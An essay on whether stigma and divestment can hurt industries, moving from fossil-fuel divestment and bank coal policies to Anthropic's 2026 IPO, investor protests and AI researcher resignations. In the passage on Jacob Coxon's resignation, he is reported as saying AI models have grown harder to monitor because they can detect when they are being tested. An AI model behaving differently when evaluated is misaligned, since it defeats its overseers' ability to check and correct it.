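The campaign against fossil fuels began in 2012, when the climate group 350.org asked institutions to stop buying shares in fossil-fuel companies and to sell their existing shares within five years. More than 1,600 institutions, with total assets of around $40 trillion, have since made some commitment to divest. That total includes everything these institutions own, not just the fossil-fuel investments they sold.

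In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (2021), Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues compared 33 countries between 2000 and 2015 and found that oil and gas companies raised less new money where more institutions had pledged to divest. But financial institutions in countries with many pledges and strict environmental rules provided more money to oil and gas companies abroad, so some of the money withheld at home went to other countries instead. The lower fundraising at home may also have had other causes, since new oil fields are probably harder to get approved in countries where many institutions divest.

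The strongest evidence for an effect comes from Green and Vallee's *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2024). They identified 82 banks that announced limits on financing coal between 2014 and 2021. Many of these policies had large exceptions, so Green and Vallee scored each one by the share of typical coal deals it would forbid. The Japanese bank MUFG, which refused to finance new coal power plants and one kind of mining, scored 0.14 out of 1. Barclays, whose limits tightened on a schedule, scored 0.93.

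Banks might adopt strict policies when their coal customers are already failing, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Green and Vallee therefore recorded which banks each coal company used from 2009 to 2013, before the policies existed, and measured how strict those banks later became. They compared companies of similar size, and companies in the same country, in each year, so that a national law or a fall in the price of competing energy would not distort the result. Before the policies, growth in a coal company's borrowing did not meaningfully predict its later exposure to them.

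Green and Vallee measured companies' exposure to strict banks in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies typically differ. A company one standard deviation more exposed raised about 20 percent less debt a year. After 2015, a coal plant was 41 percent more likely to close in any given year if its owner was one standard deviation more exposed. They found no statistically detectable sign that companies replaced the money by going to new banks or issuing shares. Their draft estimated that the policies had prevented about a gigaton of carbon dioxide emissions, but the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* lowers this to 0.62 gigaton. Even that may overstate the benefit if, as in the draft, it leaves out emissions from the power that replaced the coal.

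The result also depends heavily on five banks, which account for 88 percent of the weight in the main estimate. An unusual change in the fortunes of those banks' customers could have distorted the estimate. Green and Vallee noted that these banks were important in coal finance, which makes their influence less surprising.

Coal is unusually vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Mines and power plants cost a great deal to build and take decades to pay for themselves, and their owners rely on banks that know them. The banks that adopted policies had provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt financing. When fewer banks take part, borrowers can turn to other lenders. Green and Vallee cite research finding that borrowers affected by Operation Choke Point, a U.S. Justice Department effort to make banks drop certain customers, completely replaced their lost loans.

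Banks may also announce a policy and barely change what they do. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied American banks' earlier policies against mountaintop removal, coal mining that blasts away the tops of mountains. On average, neither lending nor mining changed meaningfully, though banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. Benoit Jamet and a co-author examined 111 banks in 31 countries and found that their coal policies were mostly partial. These followed the energy and environmental policies of the banks' home countries, so some of what looks like the banks' own disapproval may come from government.

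Whitehaven, an Australian coal company, shows that a coal producer can still raise money when funding becomes harder to get. In 2020 its finance chief said its banking relationships were strong, but by 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding. Later that year Whitehaven agreed to buy two mines from the mining company BHP for at least $3.2 billion, and it borrowed about $1.1 billion for the purchase, largely from private credit funds. The mines produce coal for making steel, which lenders tend to view more favorably than coal for power plants.

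### If the money hardly moves, does the stigma matter?

Campaigners respond to the evidence about share prices by saying they never expected to bankrupt anyone by selling shares. A University of Cambridge report on divestment described their view that stigmatizing fossil-fuel companies counteracts the companies' political power and prepares the public for new laws. It also described the opposing view that divestment is a hollow gesture and that institutions should do something more likely to work.

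*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), which the environmental group WWF-UK helped to fund, made the most detailed case for stigma. It first showed how little money was at stake. University endowments and public pension funds managed about $12 trillion, of which 2 to 5 percent was in fossil-fuel shares. If all of them had divested, they would have sold $240 billion to $600 billion of shares to neutral investors. Past campaigns had moved far less than the maximum. After three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 possible organizations had substantially divested from tobacco.

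Ansar and colleagues thought the stigma could hurt companies much more than the share sales. A disgraced company may have trouble with suppliers, job applicants and customers, and politicians may avoid it. They saw restrictive legislation as the main danger, and activists had won it in almost every earlier campaign they reviewed. Even the expectation of a carbon tax could lower share prices, because investors with no moral objection would start to doubt the companies' future profits. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula leaves out this effect, since it assumes that neutral investors' opinion of the business hasn't changed.

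The argument from earlier campaigns is weaker than it looks, because people who are angry at an industry usually demand divestment and legislation together, and the laws might have passed without divestment. Congress, for example, required warnings on cigarette packs more than twenty years before the main push for tobacco divestment. Ansar and colleagues also illustrated the cost of stigma with Rosneft, the Russian oil company, which produced slightly more oil than ExxonMobil but was worth less than a quarter as much. But investors distrusted how Rosneft was run, which is different from moral disgust at oil.

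Some of their predictions have been accurate. They expected coal to suffer more than oil and gas, and they advised campaigners to focus on bank loans, where Green and Vallee later found the largest effects. They also expected companies to survive. ExxonMobil earned about $56 billion in 2022, and energy was the best-performing sector of the US stock market in both 2021 and 2022, mainly because fuel prices had risen.

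Their claim about suppliers fits the history of the Carmichael coal mine in Australia, owned by the Indian conglomerate Adani. After years of protest, many banks refused to fund the mine and many insurers refused to cover it. In 2018 Adani announced a much smaller version, which it paid for itself, and the mine began exporting coal at the end of 2021. The refusals seem to have helped delay and shrink the project, but Adani was rich enough to build it anyway. The effect on recruitment is harder to judge, because students also avoid the oil industry when oil prices are low.

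The prediction about law has held up worst in the United States. Congress never passed a carbon tax. Its main climate law, passed in 2022, subsidized clean energy, and in 2025 Congress cut many of those subsidies. Politicians in states that produce oil and gas also began to punish those who stigmatized the industry. A 2021 Texas law required state funds to divest from financial companies that boycott energy companies, and in 2024 a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Devers and colleagues note that a stigma usually stays within one audience, and the disrepute of oil companies at many universities did not spread to Texas officials, who treated BlackRock as disreputable instead.

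After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, financial companies quickly backed out of their climate promises. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in the summer of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock left, and returned in 2026 with looser commitments. The oil company BP cut its planned spending on renewable energy and raised its spending on oil and gas. In January 2026 the United States formally left the Paris climate agreement.

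These retreats suggest that many banks had responded to pressure without regarding fossil fuels as shameful, since they changed course when the pressure reversed. But leaving an alliance doesn't require a bank to resume lending to coal, and many banks kept some limits of their own. Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, so they don't show whether the effect on borrowing lasted. Plants that closed in the meantime will mostly stay closed, even if the banks have since changed their minds. Governments can still prevent further closures. The U.S. Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to keep running in May 2025, days before it was due to shut.

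### Selling the shares or voting them

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organization that behaves badly. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. A shareholder exits by selling, and exercises voice by voting on proposals and directors or pressing managers in private.

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued for voting (voice) over selling shares (exit). If a company spent $100 million on a cleaner process that prevented $150 million of harm to other people, a shareholder who owned a millionth of the company would lose $100. If she sells her shares in protest, somebody else buys them and the pollution probably continues. But if she keeps them and casts the deciding vote for the cleaner process, she loses $100 and society gains a net $50 million, so she needs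 to care only slightly about strangers to vote yes. In their model, voting therefore leads to the best result for society if most shareholders are even slightly socially responsible, while exit generally does not unless people care much more.

Selling also takes votes away from the shareholders most likely to object. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the buyers are likely to care less than the sellers did, and Ansar and colleagues gave campaigners the same warning. There is some evidence of this problem from South Africa. According to *South African Disinvestment*, American companies in which institutions held many of the shares were more likely to join fair employment and social programs for Black workers. These companies were also more likely to leave the country, which left their workers with less progressive employers.

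Investors who keep their shares and press for change have also had disappointing results. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds chose companies that already behaved better but did not significantly change how companies behaved, and seldom seemed to try through shareholder proposals. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board with the support of large asset managers. The new directors may have changed some decisions, but ExxonMobil stayed in the oil business, and two years later it agreed to buy another oil producer for about $60 billion.

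Shareholders also seem more likely to vote for a cleaner factory than to close the company. In principle, Broccardo and her co-authors' argument covers both votes, as long as the harm is greater than the loss and shareholders have most of their wealth elsewhere. But in practice, many of the votes are cast by professional managers, who generally have a legal duty to protect their clients' savings. Voice therefore suits campaigners who want a company to behave better more than those who, like Miller, object to its purpose.

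### Could costlier money make a company worse?

Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue raise a different objection in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*. They found that companies that already polluted heavily became more polluting when capital became more expensive. Clean companies changed little when capital became cheaper, because they had few emissions left to cut. The average "brown" company in their data emitted about 260 times as much greenhouse gas per dollar of revenue as the average "green" one, so a small worsening among brown companies could cancel a large improvement among green ones.

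Their explanation is that cleaner production usually requires spending now for a benefit later. A company short of money will postpone that spending and get what it can out of its existing equipment. On this view, divestment is harmless only because it barely raises the cost of capital, and a more successful campaign could do damage.

Green and Vallee's finding that costlier capital reduced emissions seems to conflict with Hartzmark and Shue's result, but the two studies measured different things. Hartzmark and Shue looked mainly at emissions per dollar of revenue across many industries, where a company can often choose between a dirty and a cleaner way to make the same product. A coal plant has much less room to become cleaner, so the main way to cut its emissions is to run it less or close it. Which result is the better guide to AI depends on what an AI company would give up first if it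 ran short of money. It might train fewer large models, or it might cut safety research and release products sooner to bring in revenue.

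## Can stigma reach the investors in AI?

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first company devoted mainly to frontier AI to go public, and it raised more than any company had in a stock-market debut. Most Americans were telling pollsters that they wanted AI development to slow down or stop, so the sale tested whether investors would act on that unease.

### Where the money comes from

Google can pay for much of its AI research out of its advertising profits, which disapproving investors cannot withhold. But even Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

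Anthropic and OpenAI had no older business to fund them, so they needed outside investors from the start. Many of those investors also sell them computing power. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Critics call such deals circular financing because the investor gets much of its money back as sales. Such an investor would lose a large customer if it refused to invest. Amazon and Google, which own roughly 15 and 14 percent of Anthropic, also build rival models, so selling those shares would hardly free them from a stigma on frontier AI.

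Venture capital firms and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, have bought large stakes too. Anthropic has sometimes been choosier than these investors. It ruled out Saudi money in 2024, but in July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign fund invested that September.

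Pension funds, universities and churches probably care most about how their investments look, because they answer to members, students or believers who may object. They were also the main targets of the campaigns against tobacco and coal. A venture fund answers to a small number of investors who mostly want a high return. Individual buyers are hard to shame because they answer to nobody and their friends rarely know what shares they own. Anthropic set aside around 20 percent of its offering for individual buyers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO*.

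### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

A company that offers shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus listing what could harm the investment. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, and the list filled 93 of its 335 pages. The Associated Press noted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that the list from SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, had filled 38 pages.

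Anthropic acknowledged that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers built and ran it without enough safeguards. It warned that an accident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. This is close to what Devers and colleagues mean by organizational stigma.

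Anthropic also warned that its positions on political and social issues, or its failure to take a position, could anger customers, governments, employees and advocacy groups, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It told investors that it might fail to keep important staff and that competition for qualified people was exceptionally intense. This is a different problem from stigma, since an engineer who leaves for a better offer usually goes to another AI company. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays a report that Amodei feared large financial incentives would make it harder to keep employees who were committed to the company's mission.

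These warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thought a backlash was. The finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly publish long lists of risks before selling shares. Shareholders who ignored a warning also have a weaker case if they later sue. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and described most alignment failures as if they were ordinary business problems.

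Investors also have little financial reason to respond to a risk of extinction, even if they believe in it. Mowshowitz joked that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically. Shares in a supermarket would do no better, so someone who sells Anthropic to buy them has not protected her savings from that outcome. She would need a moral reason to sell, or a belief that selling makes the catastrophe less likely. Smaller failures, however, can hurt one company and spare the rest. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow.

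### The comptroller and the protesters

The most prominent objection from within finance came from Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people. In October he wrote to Amodei asking him to delay the offering until Anthropic had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. "Prudence should not only be shown with respect to the pace of the frontier," he wrote, using Amodei's own phrase to criticize him.

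The city had little leverage over Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reported that the city's pension funds held about $330 billion, of which only about $7 million was in Anthropic, through private equity funds. It also quoted Levine's office telling AFP that the city would "automatically become long-term investors" after the offering, because it followed a stock index that was likely to include the company. Anthropic went ahead with the offering five weeks later.

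Levine had tried something similar in May, when he joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS in objecting to the control that SpaceX's planned structure would give its managers. NYC Comptroller (2026) put the three investors' combined assets at more than $1 trillion. SpaceX still raised $75 billion in June.

Street protesters objected to the Anthropic sale for other reasons. Stop Funding Billionaires, a coalition of unions, student groups and community organizations, demonstrated outside the company's New York and San Francisco offices on November 9 and 10 and demanded that it cancel the offering. The campaign's main complaint was that workers' retirement savings would end up in an expensive, speculative stock. The organizer, Jonathan Westin, compared Anthropic to the banks of the 2008 financial crisis, Infobae reported. Police arrested him and four others in New York.

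The coalition helped organize another protest, in Times Square on the first day of trading, under the slogan "Stop Tech Oligarchs". It argued that insiders would cash out and leave teachers and firefighters with the losses. According to Common Dreams, one arrested protester called in the same sentence for a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble burst. But pensions and the power of billionaires got far more attention than extinction. That matters for Miller's theory because an objection to losing money weakens if the shares do well, while someone who thinks it is wrong to build superintelligence has more to object to as the company succeeds.

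People who did fear for humanity's survival rallied in San Francisco that day. At one rally, former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about AI that develops more AI without human involvement. At another, members of Stop AI sat in front of Anthropic's entrance until police arrested four of them. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reports that both groups asked for government action, which fits the wider movement's preference for law over shaming investors. The day before, about 80 researchers, executives and academics had signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless. One was Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

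### The largest debut on record

On November 10, Anthropic and its banks proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Investors then ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, Bloomberg reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. Buyers who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more than they want, so true demand was probably lower. It was still enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares.

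On November 18, Anthropic and its seven founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. The founders received almost $2 billion of that for their own shares. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private sale. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and other shares it had promised. Reuters reported the same amounts in *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, published by Prothom Alo.

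The shares opened the next day at $111.50, reached $115 and closed at $97.17, up 17.1 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If Anthropic had sold all its new shares at the closing price, it would have received about $13.6 billion more. The asset manager Harbor Capital had launched a fund holding companies closely linked to Anthropic, such as its suppliers. Harbor expected that link to attract buyers, whereas Miller hopes that disgrace will spread from an AI company to those around it.

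The sale does not prove that investors were indifferent to public opinion, because public anger may have lowered the price somewhat by making new laws seem likelier. In early October there was talk of a $2 trillion valuation, but AI shares fell in the weeks before the debut. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, which carried a CBS report, listed investors' worries about the debt behind new data centers and a possible crackdown by Democrats after the midterm elections. Jensen Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia had also shaken them. Nobody can separate the effect of public anger on the price from the effects of these other concerns.

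### Owners who never chose

Many people will own Anthropic shares through index funds without choosing to. An index fund buys the companies on a list, called an index, and usually gives more weight to those whose publicly traded shares are worth more. Several indexes can add a very large new company after five trading days. The Nasdaq-100 can add one after 15 trading days if it ranks among the index's 40 largest companies. The S&P 500, which retirement plans use most, kept a stricter rule requiring a year of trading and a record of profit, so Anthropic probably can't join it before late 2027.

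The amounts are small at first. Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers, expected only 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's shares to be available to the public, and estimated that the company would start at 0.05 to 0.15 percent of Vanguard's total US stock market fund. A saver with $100,000 in that fund would hold $50 to $150 of Anthropic. If a third of the $330 billion in New York City's pension funds followed an index with the same weights, the city would own $55 million to $165 million of Anthropic, at least seven times what it owned when Levine wrote his letter.

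That amount should grow as insiders sell. Most earlier shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, and the founders and other large holders up to a year. When those shares reach the market, many indexes will raise Anthropic's weight, and the funds that follow them will have to buy more. These funds buy regardless of whether the company is reputable or the price is fair, so they dependably buy shares that other investors refuse on principle.

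A saver can't remove one company from an ordinary index fund, but she can move to a fund that excludes it if her retirement plan offers one. A pension board has more power because it can tell its managers to follow the index without certain companies, much as CalPERS does with tobacco. But the board must decide to exclude Anthropic and defend that decision to its members, whereas it can own the shares by doing nothing.

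Excluding the largest companies is harder still for a fund that wants to own the whole market. Norway's sovereign fund, the largest in the world, excludes tobacco companies and many coal companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the fund might otherwise have to sell some of the biggest American technology companies because of their work for Israel. The companies at issue included Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, and a fund that wanted to shun the backers of frontier AI would have to give up the same shares.

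Shareholders who keep their shares cannot easily influence the company either. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Engine No. 1 won seats on ExxonMobil's board because other shareholders agreed with it, but a campaigner at Anthropic could persuade every public shareholder and still lose the vote. The arrangement also protects the founders from shareholders who want the company to move faster, so someone worried about safety might not want to abolish it.

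### What would a refusal cost?

Berk and van Binsbergen's formula for the cost of shunning gives a rough estimate of what Anthropic would lose if more investors refused its shares. As before, assume that investors expect shares to earn 6 percentage points more than a safe asset. If the American stock market is worth $75 trillion, Anthropic at $1.5 trillion would be 2 percent of it. Its shares are too new to have a useful record, so suppose their correlation with the rest of the market is 0.6.

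A second version assumes that investors shun all the large technology and chip companies behind frontier AI, and that these companies make up 35 percent of the market and have a correlation of 0.85 with everything else. The last column applies the extra cost to the $105.4 billion that Anthropic itself received from the public and private sales.

| Investors refuse to own | Share of wealth refusing | Extra cost of capital, in basis points | Extra cost to Anthropic per year |
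|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2% | 0.16 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 10% | 0.85 | $9 million |
| Anthropic | 50% | 7.7 | $81 million |
| The whole group | 2% | 1.2 | $12.5 million |
| The whole group | 10% | 6.5 | $68 million |
| The whole group | 50% | 58 | $614 million |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $9 million every 70 minutes. If investors holding half of all invested wealth refused to own any of the companies behind AI, the extra cost would equal a little over three days' revenue. Even if Anthropic's shares moved quite independently of the market, a refusal by 10 percent of investors would cost it only about $14 million a year.

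Shunning only Anthropic is easier for an investor, but it has very little effect on the company because other investors can absorb 2 percent of the market without much extra risk. Shunning the whole group would have a larger effect, but few pension boards would agree to give up a third of the market, including many of its most profitable companies.

Fear of new laws, which Ansar and colleagues considered the main danger to a stigmatized industry, could matter far more. If investors had seen a one in ten chance of a law that would halve Anthropic's future profits, its shares would have been worth about 5 percent less, and the company would have raised roughly $5 billion less by selling the same number of shares.

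### The lenders behind the data centers

The research on coal suggests that campaigners would do better to approach lenders, but Anthropic itself doesn't need to borrow from banks soon. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after the offering at about $237 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, but only about $70 billion of that is due within a year.

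The companies that build Anthropic's data centers are more exposed, because many borrow to buy chips and buildings. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that if such financing became scarcer or more expensive, its suppliers might deliver computing capacity late, charge more for it or not deliver it at all. A one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate on $100 billion of such debt would cost the borrowers $1 billion a year, more than any refusal in the table would cost Anthropic.

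It is much less clear that disgrace could cause such a rise. The banks that left coal were giving up a declining business, and Whitehaven still replaced them with private credit funds. But AI is growing quickly, and 22 banks helped to sell Anthropic's shares. Lenders are already cautious about the AI industry's debts for financial reasons. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, which many cautious funds require. A moral campaign might have more effect on lenders who were already looking for a reason to lend less, as may have happened with Chase in South Africa.

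Losing customers could hurt Anthropic sooner than losing investors. Most of its customers pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so a fall in sales would quickly strain its finances. In 2025 nearly a quarter of its revenue came from two customers, neither of which had a long-term contract.

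## Can stigma reach AI researchers?

An AI company that loses an investor can take someone else's money and be no worse off. Good researchers are harder to replace, and unlike most shareholders, they have to tell people what they do for a living. So if stigma weakens AI companies anywhere, it should be in hiring and keeping staff. But a departure is an effect of stigma only if the researcher leaves because other people think badly of her job, as Miller expects, and not if she has decided for herself that the work is too dangerous.

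### What people charge for a disreputable job

In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked seniors at Cornell University to choose between pairs of jobs with the same pay and duties. In one pair they could write advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes, and almost nine in ten preferred the Cancer Society. Frank then asked how much extra the other job would have to pay for them to take it. The median answer for Camel was $15,000 a year, around half a typical starting salary at the time. A few very high answers pulled the average up to about $24,000.

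The students did not have to act on their answers, and people probably exaggerate their scruples in that situation. The survey also can't distinguish shame from conscience, since a student might refuse to sell cigarettes even if nobody would find out.

Executives' actual pay is better evidence of outside disapproval. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, found that executives at American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned significantly more than executives elsewhere. They argue that the extra pay makes up for personal drawbacks of the job. The chief executives were less likely to sit on other companies' boards, and other employers were more reluctant to hire them. Outsiders made those decisions, so the executives' own consciences cannot explain them. Novak and Bilinski also tested whether greater skill requirements or lawsuit risk explained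 the higher pay, and found that neither did.

Executives below the chief executive also received the premium, in salary, bonuses and shares, according to Bayes Business School's *The Compensation Premium in the "Sin Industries" of Tobacco, Alcohol and Gambling*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study. Chen, Shen and Wang (2023) found that managers' pay in the same three industries also rises faster when the company does well. But *Are there any negative career consequences for executives* looked for these effects outside the United States and found no significant difference in pay and no lasting harm to directors' careers. Disrepute may therefore harm executives much more in some countries than in others.

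The most relevant research on ordinary employees is *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, in which Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu used official Swedish records that match workers to employers. They found that people in environmentally sustainable industries earned roughly a tenth less than similar people in other industries, and they interpret the difference as pay that workers are willing to give up to do work they believe in. The gap was larger among highly skilled workers, which suggests that AI researchers might care a good deal about what their employer stands for. But that could also help a company like Anthropic, which offers recruits a mission as well as a salary.

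### How people in tainted jobs keep their self-respect

The sociologist Everett Hughes used the term "dirty work" for jobs that other people find degrading. In their 1999 article *"How Can You Do It?"*, Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner asked why people who do dirty work often think well of themselves even though they know what others think of it.

Ashforth and Kreiner attributed this to what members of an occupation tell each other. Workers can give the job a better meaning, as undertakers do when they say they help the bereaved. They can give a small worthwhile part of the work more weight than a large unpleasant one, or focus on parts that carry no taint, such as the pay or the skill. They can also dismiss their critics as ignorant or hypocritical and listen to their supporters instead. A worker can hardly keep this up alone, but contempt from outside tends to push colleagues together, which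 can strengthen the group that protects them from it.

AI researchers already have most of these defenses. Some can give their work a better meaning by saying that a less careful company would otherwise build superintelligence, much as the weapons scientists at Livermore gave theirs one. Others can concentrate on the mathematics, or dismiss their critics as people who have never trained a model. Ashforth and Kreiner also thought that prestige makes a tainted occupation easier to defend, and AI research has far more prestige than undertaking does.

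Their article is theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies. If the theory applies there, insults from strangers should have little effect on researchers, or even make them more loyal, while criticism from a respected colleague would be much harder to dismiss.

### Petroleum engineering and the price of oil

Undergraduate enrollment in petroleum engineering at American universities fell by about 75 percent between 2014 and 2023, according to Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University who tracks it. The oil industry also has a poor reputation among young people. In a 2017 poll by the consulting firm EY, 62 percent of American teenagers said a career in oil and gas did not appeal to them. These two facts alone do not show that climate campaigners shamed students out of the field.

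But the price of oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016, and oil companies laid off tens of thousands of people. Much the same had happened in the 1980s, before most people had heard of global warming. More than 10,000 undergraduates were studying petroleum engineering early in that decade, but enrollment fell by more than half after oil prices collapsed in 1986.

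The stronger evidence for stigma comes from 2022, when oil rose above $100 again but students did not rush back to the industry as they had in earlier booms. Shame may be part of the reason, but students may also have stayed away because they remembered the layoffs of 2020 or expected electric cars to reduce demand for oil during a forty-year career.

Pay data help distinguish these explanations. If companies had wanted as many engineers as before but shame had kept students away, companies would have had to raise pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median pay of petroleum engineers rose from about $130,000 in 2014 to $136,000 in 2023. Consumer prices rose by nearly 30 percent over the same period, so pay fell by almost a fifth after inflation. This suggests that demand for engineers fell more than supply did. American oil production reached a record in 2023, so the shortage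 of students had not held it back by then.

### Did stigma hold back behavior genetics?

Miller's main example from science is behavior genetics, the study of how genes influence what people do. He claims that political hostility was extremely successful in slowing the field by deterring students, cutting off government grants and keeping the research out of leading journals.

Stigma has reached some researchers in other fields. In 1992 the National Institutes of Health froze its funding for a conference on genetics and crime after a public outcry, delaying the conference until 1995. Scientists who make claims about race and intelligence have lost posts and honors, and many students must have noticed.

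Yet behavior genetics as a whole grew a great deal. In 2015 a review in *Nature Genetics* combined 2,748 publications on twins from the previous half century. The first large search for genetic variants linked to years of schooling, in 2013, included about 126,000 people, and a later one, in 2022, included about 3 million. Both appeared in leading journals. Cheap DNA testing explains much of that growth, and the field might have grown faster without the hostility. Still, Miller's description fits a few highly controversial questions much better than it fits the field.

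The sociologist Aaron Panofsky argued in *Misbehaving Science* (2014) that the attacks also led behavior geneticists to close ranks against outsiders and made provocative claims a way to get attention. This is close to what Ashforth and Kreiner would predict. Behavior geneticists were easier to pressure than AI researchers are now, because they depended on universities and public grants. An AI company pays its researchers out of its own revenue and doesn't need a journal to publish their work.

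### Why Jacob Coxon left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, made the most widely read resignation from an AI company on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026).

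*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's full text. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He ended by asking other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to call for different conditions. Fortune (2026) described this kind of appeal as employees asking former colleagues whether they still want to lend their labor to the technology.

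Mills interviewed Coxon for Axios the next day (*Scoop*, 2026). Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He said AI models had become harder to monitor, partly because they can detect when someone is testing them. That and the pressure to win were his breaking point. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

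These are all judgments about danger. Coxon didn't mention feeling embarrassed about his job or having friends or relatives who disapproved of it. He might have left such things out because the fate of humanity is a more dignified reason to resign than social disapproval, but the simplest reading is that he was more frightened than ashamed.

Reputation does seem to have affected his previous move. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, says he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. OpenAI thus lost a researcher because of its worse reputation, but he went straight to a competitor and did the same kind of work there.

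Such moves are common. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, points out that Andrej Karpathy moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. He thinks that many people leave the industry for Coxon's reasons and that the press ignores them because moves between companies make better gossip. He may be right, but he gives no figures for how many people leave.

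### Shaya Zarkesh and earlier departures

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon and published a letter to his former colleagues on December 1. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese account of a *Business Insider* article, he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He then talked to hundreds of people in AI and the media, which made him more confident in his decision.

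Outside opinion influenced Zarkesh only after he had resigned. While he worked at Anthropic, he had described its culture as a kind of hive mind, and in the letter he urged his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry. This fits Ashforth and Kreiner's idea that a close group protects its members from what outsiders think. But his main complaint was that Anthropic distrusted its rivals too much, and he wrote that he himself had been too prejudiced against Sam Altman, so his criticism doesn't make him an ally of Miller.

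Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian report, cites a June 2025 Axios count of at least ten people, including senior managers, who had left leading AI companies over safety concerns. That is a tiny fraction of the thousands who work there, but the count includes only people whose reasons became public.

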